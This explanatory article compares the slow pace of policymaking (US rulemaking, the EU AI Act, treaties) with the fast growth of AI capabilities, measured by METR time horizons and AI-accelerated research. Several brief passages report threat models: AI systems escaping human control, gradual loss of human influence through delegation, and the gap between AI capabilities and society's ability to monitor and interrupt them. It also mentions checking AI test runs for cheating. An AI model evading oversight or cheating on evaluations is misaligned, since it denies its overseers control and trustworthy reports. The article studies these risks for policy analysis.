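# The mismatch between the pace of policy and the pace of technological risk

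## What is the mismatch between policy and technological risk?

Governments deal with dangerous technologies through policies such as statutes, treaties, technical standards, licences and bans. These take time to make and more time to work, and the danger develops independently of them. The mismatch between policy and technological risk is this difference in timing. When it is large, a law can come into force after the harm it was meant to prevent, or lapse while the danger is still there. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) traces the idea to the sociologist William Ogburn, who argued in 1922 that tools and machines change faster than the institutions around them, and called the difference "cultural lag".

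The mismatch involves three processes that happen at the same time. The risk grows as a technology becomes more powerful and more people use it. Knowledge about the risk grows as researchers run tests, collect accident reports and debate what they mean. Policy develops as officials draft, negotiate and enforce rules.

Knowledge and policy should be considered separately, because governments may know enough about a risk and still not act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to produce, lists commercial competition, unclear liability and poor coordination between countries as well as gaps in the science. These other difficulties "persist even when evidence is available". A system's power is also different from how widely it is used. A modest system in every office exposes more people than a powerful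 one that never leaves the laboratory. One expert surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of the future of European AI policy, was particularly worried about use, and thought that people were taking up AI faster than anyone could understand its effects.

### When policy comes too late

*Policy lag* is the time from the first credible warning of a risk until a policy against it takes effect. *Lead time* is the time from the same warning until the *point of no return*, after which nobody can undo a harm or remove an entrenched technology without unacceptable expense or disruption.

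A point of no return can arise in more than one way. Some harms, such as the extinction of a species, are physically permanent. Other changes become permanent because people build on top of them. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a collection by lawyers, engineers and ethicists, describes this as lock-in: a technology acquires so many connections to other economic and technical systems that significant change becomes difficult or impossible. For example, English towns kept their own local times until the railways needed a common one, and the telegraph and the modern capital market grew up around the same network. A country could still have torn up its tracks, but none would have accepted the losses. Because an "acceptable cost" is partly a matter of judgment, two people who agree on every fact may still put the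 point of no return in different years if they disagree about what reversal would be worth.

Policy is in time only if

R + D + I + E < L

where L is the lead time and the left side is the policy lag, in four stages. Recognition (R) lasts until the people with power to act accept the warning as a reason for acting. Decision (D) is the time they take to choose a measure and pass it. Implementation (I) covers the detailed rules, the hiring of inspectors and the changes that firms must make. The time to take effect (E) is the delay between compliance and any change in the danger itself.

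In a hypothetical case, scientists publish a credible warning about an industrial chemical five years before the damage becomes permanent. Recognition, decision and implementation take two years each, and concentrations of the chemical take another year to fall. The policy lag is seven years, so the policy is two years late. The table compares this case with two attempts to do better.

| Years | Original course | Officials act on the day of the warning | One year saved at each of three stages |
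|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Implementation | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Time to take effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy lag | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Result with a lead time of 5 | two years late | no margin, so still too late | one year to spare |

Acting on weaker evidence shortens only the recognition stage, which takes two of the seven years in this case. Even if officials demanded no further proof, they would not have a working policy until year five, when the damage is already becoming permanent. Acting on weaker evidence might also lengthen the decision stage, because opponents would have more to dispute.

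The other stages need different remedies. A legislature can decide faster by delegating the choice to an agency, or by agreeing beforehand what it will do if the warning comes. An agency can draft standards and train inspectors before the vote. The time a measure takes to have an effect is the hardest to shorten, because it depends on chemistry or on how long people keep their old equipment. The choice of measure still makes some difference, since a recall works faster than a ban on new sales.

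A harder problem is that nobody knows the lead time, L, when the warning arrives. Suppose, in the same invented case, that L is equally likely to be 3, 5, 8 or 12 years. A policy lag of seven years then has an even chance of being short enough, and a lag of four years has three chances in four. Real warnings seldom include even this much information. A United Nations scientific panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. The UN News account in allAfrica's *AI Explained* (2026) relays the panel's warning that the window for effective global governance is open but may not stay open for long, a claim about lead time that includes no number.

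The inequality also assumes that harm arrives all at once. Many harms accumulate instead, so a partial rule that starts early is worth having even if the complete one comes late. Kim's model of this kind of harm plots one curve for the spread of generative AI and another for the coverage of institutions, and defines "social burden" as the area between them wherever the technology is ahead. In the model, starting the rules a year earlier cuts the burden by 64.2%, while shortening the rollout from two years to one cuts it by 30.3%.

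Much of that result comes from how Kim set up the model. Kim puts the midpoint of institutional coverage at the start date plus half the rollout, so starting a year earlier brings the midpoint forward by a year, while shortening the rollout by a year brings it forward by six months. Both strategies reach 90% coverage on the same date, about 2.7 years after the release of ChatGPT, which is the model's starting point. If preventing a sudden harm required 90% coverage, they would do equally well. Kim offers the percentages as illustrations of a tendency, and they are reasonable ones for slow, cumulative harm.

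### Risks that outrun policy and risks that outlast it

Policy can come too late because the lead time is short, and advanced AI is the main current case. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Their example is a rule that sets duties according to the computing power a developer uses to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works out an answer. The rule's threshold does not count this additional power, so a law of this kind can pass on time and still measure the wrong thing.

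"Advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems, which can do tasks such as writing software, analysing data and carrying out long assignments with little supervision. Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable answers and, at the extreme, systems that escape human control) and systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market and the erosion of people's ability to decide for themselves. Some of these harms are already happening, while others are uncertain but could be severe.

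The most serious fears concern outcomes that are permanent by definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's course. It cautions that these possibilities are not established forecasts, and that each step from an initial failure to a permanent outcome needs a separate argument. In its account, the loss of influence need not begin with a disaster. People might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, and eventually have no realistic way of taking them back. Delegation alone is not a permanent loss of influence, since people may keep the means to reverse it. But if those means disappeared gradually, the lead time could run out without any event that people would notice.

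Climate change and nuclear waste present the opposite problem, because policy on them has to keep working long after it takes effect. Spent reactor fuel stays hazardous for many thousands of years, and some of the carbon dioxide that a power station emits today will stay in the air for a comparable time. Elected governments commonly serve four or five years. The lead time for such a risk may be decades, which comfortably satisfies the inequality, but the policy can still fail if it does not last. A carbon tax that takes effect in time achieves little if a later government repeals it after two elections. A store for nuclear waste must hold for longer than any state has lasted. Climate change can also belong to both kinds of risk, since warming may cross particular thresholds soon and the consequences may then last for millennia.

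Fast and slow risks both push governments to decide with little understanding, but for different reasons. With a fast risk, governments have to choose before researchers have finished, or even begun, the relevant studies. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports a press release in which the UN panel said that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but may have lost the chance to use it by the time the science is settled. With a slow risk, governments may have decades of research, but no one can observe the outcome of their choice. Engineers can test the rock and canisters for a nuclear waste store and study natural deposits, but they cannot observe the store for ten thousand years before filling it.

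### The pacing problem and the parts of governance lag

Legal scholars usually discuss the mismatch in speed as the *pacing problem*, the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, said in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The 2011 collection that Marchant edited with Allenby and Herkert divides the problem in two. Legislators write rules for a technology as it exists at the time, and the technology then changes. The legislatures, agencies and courts that could revise those rules have also become slower.

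The book's best example of a snapshot comes from air pollution. In 1990 the US Congress imposed a rising scale of duties on states whose air exceeded the federal limit for ozone, and tied the scale to the limit then in force. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit periodically. In 1997 the agency changed the limit, and the scale of duties no longer made sense.

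*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines the pacing problem more strongly, as a "structural inability" of legal institutions to keep up. The ozone case does not support this stronger definition. Congress wrote the review requirement itself and could have tied the duties to whatever limit was current, so a more careful statute would have avoided the failure. Marchant's later position is also less fatalistic. In *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem* (2020), Marchant argued that no single tool would suffice and recommended combining several imperfect ones and compensating for the flaws of each.

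The pacing problem concerns speed, but policy can move more slowly than technology without being late, because the timing condition depends on dates. Marchant and colleagues cite the exponential growth of computing power and biological knowledge as evidence of acceleration. Those figures measure technological progress, and risk does not necessarily grow at the same rate.

Sienicki and Sienicki define the gap as G = C_AI − C_control, where C_AI is the consequential capabilities of AI systems and C_control is society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, G widens. This may be harmless while existing safeguards have margin to spare, but the gap may also already be unsafe even if it is not widening. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so G can help organise questions but cannot be used to calculate a deadline.

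More practical units come from Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, which concerns robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, and mainly their effects on work. Liu divides governance lag into three parts, each with its own clock:

- Observational lag is the time until deployment and its effects become reliably visible.
- Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response.
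- Distributive lag is the time from measurable harm to wages, hours or regional employment until support reaches the people affected.

Liu stops these clocks only when there is a substantive response, such as a new enforceable duty, a formal review or funding that has been paid out. Ministerial speeches and preliminary consultations don't count.

Observational lag can arise in a warehouse when mobile robots take over carrying goods while staff go on picking, packing and checking. Nobody loses a job, so the employment statistics stay the same, although the content of the work and the demand for labour have changed. Liu admits that there is little direct data on general-purpose robots and that they may spread slowly, since every site needs capital, safety certification and a new workflow. Liu argues that the speed of government determines whether anyone detects and softens the damage before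 it becomes entrenched. This is a narrower claim than the title suggests, since it does not mean that slow government will always do more damage than lost jobs.

These parts correspond roughly to the stages of the timing condition. Observational lag makes up most of the recognition stage, and institutional lag covers decision and some of implementation. Distributive lag has no exact counterpart, because it measures the time until help arrives, not until the danger recedes. Liu's three intervals may overlap, so they cannot simply be added together. Workers can also wait years for support even where the data are excellent. Liu also proposes that governments record coverage as well as speed. A regulator that responded to every reported deployment within a month would still be far behind if firms reported only one in ten.

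## How long does it take to make policy?

The most careful measurements of policy lag cover only one part of it, the writing of regulations by US federal agencies. Congress passes a statute that sets a goal, and an agency writes the detailed rules that companies must follow. The agency publishes a proposal, invites public comment and later publishes a final rule. Since agencies announce most of these steps, researchers can measure the time between them. Three organisations have done so, and their figures for a typical rule range from thirteen months to four years.

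### US regulations

The longest figure comes from *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO picked sixteen significant rules at random, two from each of eight offices in four agencies, and asked the agencies when work on each had begun. The rules took just over four years on average to reach final publication, with a range of eight months to nearly fourteen years. The average was about one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets, and seven years at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

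The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours less regulation, published a much lower figure. It found a median of 401 days for 361 rules from 2005 to 2014, each with an effect on the economy of $100 million or more. Nearly half took less than a year. Cato concluded that agencies face too few obstacles. Public Citizen, a consumer group that lobbies for stronger regulation, reported an average of 2.4 years for rules of the same economic size in *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016). For rules finished in 2015, the average was 3.4 years, which was the longest yearly average in data going back to 1996, according to Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016).

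| Study | Rules | When the clock starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 16, from 2006 to 2008 | the agency's estimate of when work began | mean of just over 4 years |
| Cato Institute | 361, from 2005 to 2014 | first entry in the official list of planned rules | median of 401 days |
| Public Citizen | rules of the same economic size, since 1996 | first entry in the same list | mean of 2.4 years |

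Much of the gap between GAO and Cato probably comes from when they start counting. In the timelines GAO published for every rule in its sample, the median is 3.4 years from the start of work, but about one year from the day the agency published its proposal, which is close to Cato's result. Cato counts from when a rule first appears in the official list, and admits that an agency may have done a lot of work by then, or hardly any. Even GAO's four years are incomplete, since officials told the auditors that staff sometimes work on an issue for years before a rulemaking formally begins.

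Cato and Public Citizen used the same list of rules, and the choice of average matters more in comparing their figures. Forty of Cato's 361 rules took over five years, which raises the mean but barely changes the median. Each group's choice of average suits its case, and both figures can be correct. The mix of agencies also affects the result. The office that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, typically takes a little over a year to make a major rule, while the air pollution office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes two and a half years.

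Critics have attacked Public Citizen's methods as well as its politics. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, accused it of excluding data and drawing arbitrary timelines in a related report. *Shining a Light on the “Midnight Rule” Boogeyman* (Tanglis, 2016), the report in question, covers rules from the last months of a presidency.

The two sides do agree that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work, is slow. Cato Institute researchers found that its four major rules took a decade on average, and Public Citizen put the average at 12.5 years. OSHA spent more than 19 years on a limit for silica dust, which damages the lungs, and estimated that the limit would save more than 500 lives a year. According to Cato, OSHA proceeds very deliberately because it expects strong resistance from industry. For a rule that restricts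 a powerful industry, OSHA's record is probably a better guide than the median, because many of the quick rules only adjust payments.

All three counts leave out rules that agencies abandoned or had not finished. They also omit the years Congress spent on the statute, and they stop at publication, before any lawsuit or the deadline for companies to comply. The full policy lag is therefore longer than any of these figures.

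It is harder to establish how much of the delay is avoidable. In Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, Dan Farber of Berkeley Law says the likely causes are difficult technical questions, procedural demands from the courts and the White House, and political pressure, but he knows of no hard evidence about how much each contributes. Farber could measure only the White House's formal review, which took about 6% of the total time for the largest rules. Public Citizen found that rules with an extra early round of public notice took 4.4 years, twice as long as the others. But the extra round may not be the cause. Farber notes that agencies may add it when a rule is already complicated or contentious.

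### The EU AI Act

For the European Union's AI Act, we can time more of the process, from the first draft to the day companies must obey the law. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU's lawmakers reached a political agreement in December 2023 (Madiega, 2024, *Artificial intelligence act*). The Act prohibits a few uses of AI and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment or policing, and others because they are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

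OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal. The draft sorted systems mainly by their intended use, but a chatbot that can write poems and medical letters has no single intended use. By April 2023, the new systems had prompted the European Parliament's negotiators to take up general-purpose AI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*. Members wanted systems like ChatGPT to meet additional requirements before companies could put them on the market.

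Commentators disagree about what the episode proves. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act* calls it a successful adaptation because lawmakers revised the text during negotiations and created separate rules for general-purpose models. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but doubt that the Act is easy to enforce or will stay up to date. The dates support the first view, at least on speed. Lawmakers agreed on the Act about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, while the high-risk duties, which were in the proposal from the beginning, still do not apply.

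The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems fell behind schedule after the Act passed. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of these duties were due to apply two years later. They are written in general terms, such as that a system must be accurate and that a person must be able to oversee it. Technical standards turn these terms into procedures that engineers can follow, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law.

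The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, before the text of the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. By September 2025, when the responsible committee presented its progress to national officials (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025), the deadline had moved to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start. The committee expected to deliver its first standards in the second half of that year. It attributed the delay to the technical difficulty, the need for agreement among participants from more than 20 countries, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. More staff would not have quickly solved a more basic problem raised by Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, which is that the EU had requested standards in areas where there was no state of the art to write down.

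The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC then changed their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and that a standard that did well in public consultation could skip the formal vote. Any comments from that consultation would have to wait for the next version. The first standard, on how a company should manage quality, appeared in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its official recognition to 14 October, ten weeks after the duties should have begun.

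*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties were due to start. Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers said the delay was needed mainly because standards and official guidance were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. They argued that costs would have risen too much without a delay.

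This argument has some merit, because a duty protects few people if companies don't know how to meet it and no authority can enforce it. However, European institutions and governments were responsible for the missing pieces, so companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from doing so. The European Commission also skipped the usual impact assessment. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) described the changes as technical, with no options "that could meaningfully be tested and compared". That is hard to accept for the postponement, which had at least two options. The Commission planned to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards, and lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million, but did not estimate the harm that the postponed duties might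 have prevented.

In *AI Act implementation timeline*, Marcelin and Killmayer (2025) expected the Act to take full effect at least three years after publication. It will now take just over four. Obligations for systems that are high-risk because of their use will apply more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed, and slightly over half of that time falls after the Act entered into force. Preparing the standards and authorities that the Act relies on faster would have helped more than a faster vote.

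### Treaties

Treaties add another stage. Diplomats first agree on a text, and then a minimum number of governments must ratify it before it binds anyone. The table gives the dates of six well-known treaties.

| Treaty | First negotiating session | Text adopted | In force | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco control | October 2000 | May 2003 | February 2005 | 4.4 |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | May 2012 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4.5 |
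| Minamata Convention (mercury) | June 2010 | October 2013 | August 2017 | 7.2 |
| High seas biodiversity | September 2018 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 7.4 |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | August 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 9.5 |
| Law of the Sea | December 1973 | April 1982 | November 1994 | 21 |

These are not a random sample, and they include only treaties that succeeded. They leave out the 1996 ban on nuclear tests, for example, which has still not entered into force.

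The two climate treaties differ most in how long ratification took. Negotiators wrote the Kyoto Protocol in a little over two years, but it took another seven to enter into force. The Paris Agreement took longer to write but entered into force eleven months after it was adopted. Both needed ratification by at least 55 countries, together responsible for 55% of the relevant emissions. The difference came from whether the largest emitters wanted to join. The United States rejected Kyoto, so the treaty could not reach its threshold until Russia joined. In 2016 the United States and China joined the Paris Agreement on the same day.

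### How fast governments can go

Legal waiting periods account for very little of this time. In the United States, a new rule can normally take effect 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is major. An agency can publish a final rule without first consulting the public if it has "good cause", for example in an emergency.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies issued 128 of the 1,177 major rules published between January 2013 and January 2025 without first publishing a proposal. Before the pandemic there were between three and ten such rules a year. There were 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. The health department declared COVID-19 an emergency on 31 January 2020, and by 6 April, nine weeks later, it had published a rule that temporarily relaxed the conditions of the main public health insurance programmes. In GAO's earlier sample, the health regulator FDA took an average of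 seven years to issue a rule.

However, many of the expedited rules had few opponents. Agencies issued 55 of them in response to COVID-19, and 30 of those concerned one programme of forgivable loans to small businesses. Companies seldom sue over a rule that offers them money, so the pandemic is only weak evidence that a government could restrain an industry in a few weeks.

The rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis are a closer comparison, because many of them restricted banks. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation and the Affordable Care Act on health insurance. By the end of 2012, the Cato Institute counted 26 major final rules under Dodd-Frank and 35 under the Affordable Care Act, and concluded that regulators can move quickly when an administration wants them to. The count leaves out rules that the two statutes required but agencies had not yet written.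 Still, 61 major rules in about two years is much faster than OSHA's pace.

The EU also passed a restriction quickly, in the same law that postponed the high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban was not among the planned measures the Commission listed in November 2025, but it was law by July 2026. Lawmakers justified the ban by citing the spread of "nudification" apps and an urgent need to prohibit them.

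So policymaking does not have to take four or ten years. But the quick cases had advantages that a new risk may lack. During the pandemic, agencies already had the powers they needed or received them from Congress within weeks. EU lawmakers could add their ban to a bill already in progress. In most of these cases, the harm was also visible, as deaths, failed banks or images of real victims. None involved a danger that experts had predicted but nobody had yet experienced, which is when acting before the point of no return would matter most.

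### What the slow steps are for

Public consultation gives an agency information it lacks and gives the people affected a chance to object before a rule binds them. GAO also lists fair treatment and political accountability as benefits of consultation. For example, the US Department of Education asked for comments after issuing an emergency rule on cancelling disabled borrowers' student loans, and changed the final version in response.

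Consulting after a rule takes effect keeps some of the benefit of consulting beforehand, but agencies often don't finish the process. GAO examined 116 "interim" rules, which take effect immediately and are open to revision. Agencies requested comments on 115 of them but issued no final rule for 64. When they did issue a final rule, they nearly always documented how they had considered the comments.

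Speed also reduced the amount of analysis. Before the pandemic, 93% of the interim rules included some information about expected costs and benefits, compared with 33% of the COVID-19 rules. Most of the drop came from the loan programme, since none of its 30 rules included this information. Of the other 25 rules, 72% did. GAO did not assess the quality of the analysis or whether the rules without it worked worse, so the figures are clearer evidence of missing information than of lower quality.

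The Cato Institute makes a stronger claim, that analysis gets worse the faster a rule moves, and cites research by the Mercatus Center, another free-market institute. Cato also cites the Supreme Court's 2015 decision against EPA's limits on mercury from power stations. The Court objected that EPA had ignored cost when it decided to regulate, an error of a kind that judicial review can catch. But the case is a poor example of haste, because EPA first decided that such limits were appropriate in 2000 and did not finish them until 2012.

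Internal review may not improve a rule either. In its earlier study, GAO found that White House review changed ten of the twelve rules subject to that review, including the binding text of five. In one, FDA cut how long dietary supplement makers must keep product samples from three years to two. This made the rule cheaper to follow but left investigators with less to test if a problem emerged later, so people will disagree about whether the change was worth the time the review took.

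Slow procedure also protects existing rules. In April 2025 a US presidential memorandum directed agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful, without prior public comment wherever the good-cause exception allowed it. GAO could not yet tell how much this would change agencies' use of the exception. If courts accept such repeals, agencies will be able to remove a safeguard as quickly as they adopted the pandemic rules, which would be a particular problem for dangers that outlast many governments.

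## How fast is advanced AI changing, and how well can the speed be measured?

The time between a proposed rule and a final one can be counted in days, but AI capability has no unit that is always the same size, as a day or a degree Celsius is. If a new model scores 80% on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) where an older one scored 40%, it is better, but nobody can say that it is twice as good. The extra questions may have been the hard ones or the easy ones, so one more point can be a large improvement or a trivial one. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that all the available measures have this fault.

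METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, avoids part of the problem by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a person needs to do it. Its measure, the *time horizon*, is now the usual basis for claims about how fast AI is improving.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. An AI model then tries each task six times, a program scores the results, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

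METR next fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the length of task that the model should complete half the time. Suppose that h is two hours and b is 1. The model then has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 20% on an eight-hour task and 80% on a half-hour task, so its horizon at 80% success is only half an hour.

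A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to the project, so the horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

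### How quickly the horizon is growing

METR's original data showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then enlarged the set of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the original set and 131 days with the larger one. With the larger set, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. The measured speed therefore depends on which tasks and years are used.

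*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A doubling time of 3.6 months is roughly 110 days, longer than the 89 days in January's estimate for the years since 2024. The update is therefore evidence that growth is rapid, but not that it has sped up.

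The horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for one model released soon afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects every task equally moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would then look shorter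 than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

The results are weaker where a task needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from the update. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing evaluations, though. METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar", presumably a lower standard than being useful, while the models of a year earlier were clearly below it.

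The likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easy when a computer can check the answer in seconds. It may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice, so there is little feedback to train on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found faster improvement mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. But some dangerous skills are also easy to check. It is quickly clear whether an attempt to break into a computer has succeeded, so a model's weak judgment in other areas does not mean that the risk of cyberattacks is low.

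### Doublings per rulemaking

If the horizon doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) over d days. At the November rate, it would double about 3.7 times, growing 13-fold, over the Cato Institute's median rulemaking time of 401 days. Over the four-year average in GAO's sample, it would double about 13 times, growing roughly 10,000-fold. The table shows the same calculation for METR's other doubling times.

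| Doubling time | Period or source | Growth in 401 days | Growth in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | 4-fold | 175-fold |
| 131 days | since 2023, new tasks | 8-fold | 2,300-fold |
| 110 days (3.6 months) | November 2026 update | 13-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 89 days | since 2024, new tasks | 23-fold | 90,000-fold |

These figures illustrate a difference in speed and are not a forecast. Starting from tasks that take a person a working week, 13-fold growth leads to tasks of about three months, which is still imaginable, while 10,000-fold growth leads to tasks of about two hundred years. METR could not time anyone on a task that long, and it is unclear what completing one would mean. The four-year column also shows that a small disagreement about the doubling time compounds into a large difference in task length. The trend could slow if developers ran short of chips or good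 ideas, or speed up if AI took over more of the research.

Danger does not rise in proportion to the horizon, and a rule does not go out of date every time the horizon doubles. The EU's ban on "nudification" systems, for example, applies however capable the model is. A rule that identifies dangerous models by a test score or an amount of computing power goes out of date much faster. Even the slowest rate in the table is a problem for that kind of rule, because the best models would improve fourfold while officials wrote it.

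### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI models now do some of the work of building their successors, which could make the trend steeper. METR investigated this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

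METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

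Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

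The public data fit other explanations too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the released models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. A pseudonymous comment, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), fits the same points with a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one.

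The difference between 1.6 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at doubled progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently" do so. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. A confidential version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A confidence interval of 1.5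 to 2.8 cannot show whether a company is above or below 2, so whoever interprets the data has a lot of discretion over when the recognition stage ends.

If the estimate is right, research itself has changed much more than the twofold figure suggests. Cotra reasons that progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, and that only algorithmic progress has sped up. If the two had contributed equally, algorithmic progress would have to triple for the total to double, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold speedup in algorithmic progress, which in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model, it varies with the square root of each, so a two- to threefold gain from labour alone requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's rough guess is ten times, because new ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally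 reported about twelve times.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The pace of progress has roughly doubled without a matching rise in the growth of computing power, which counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already determines that pace. Such a shortage could still slow progress later. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if there is no further acceleration.

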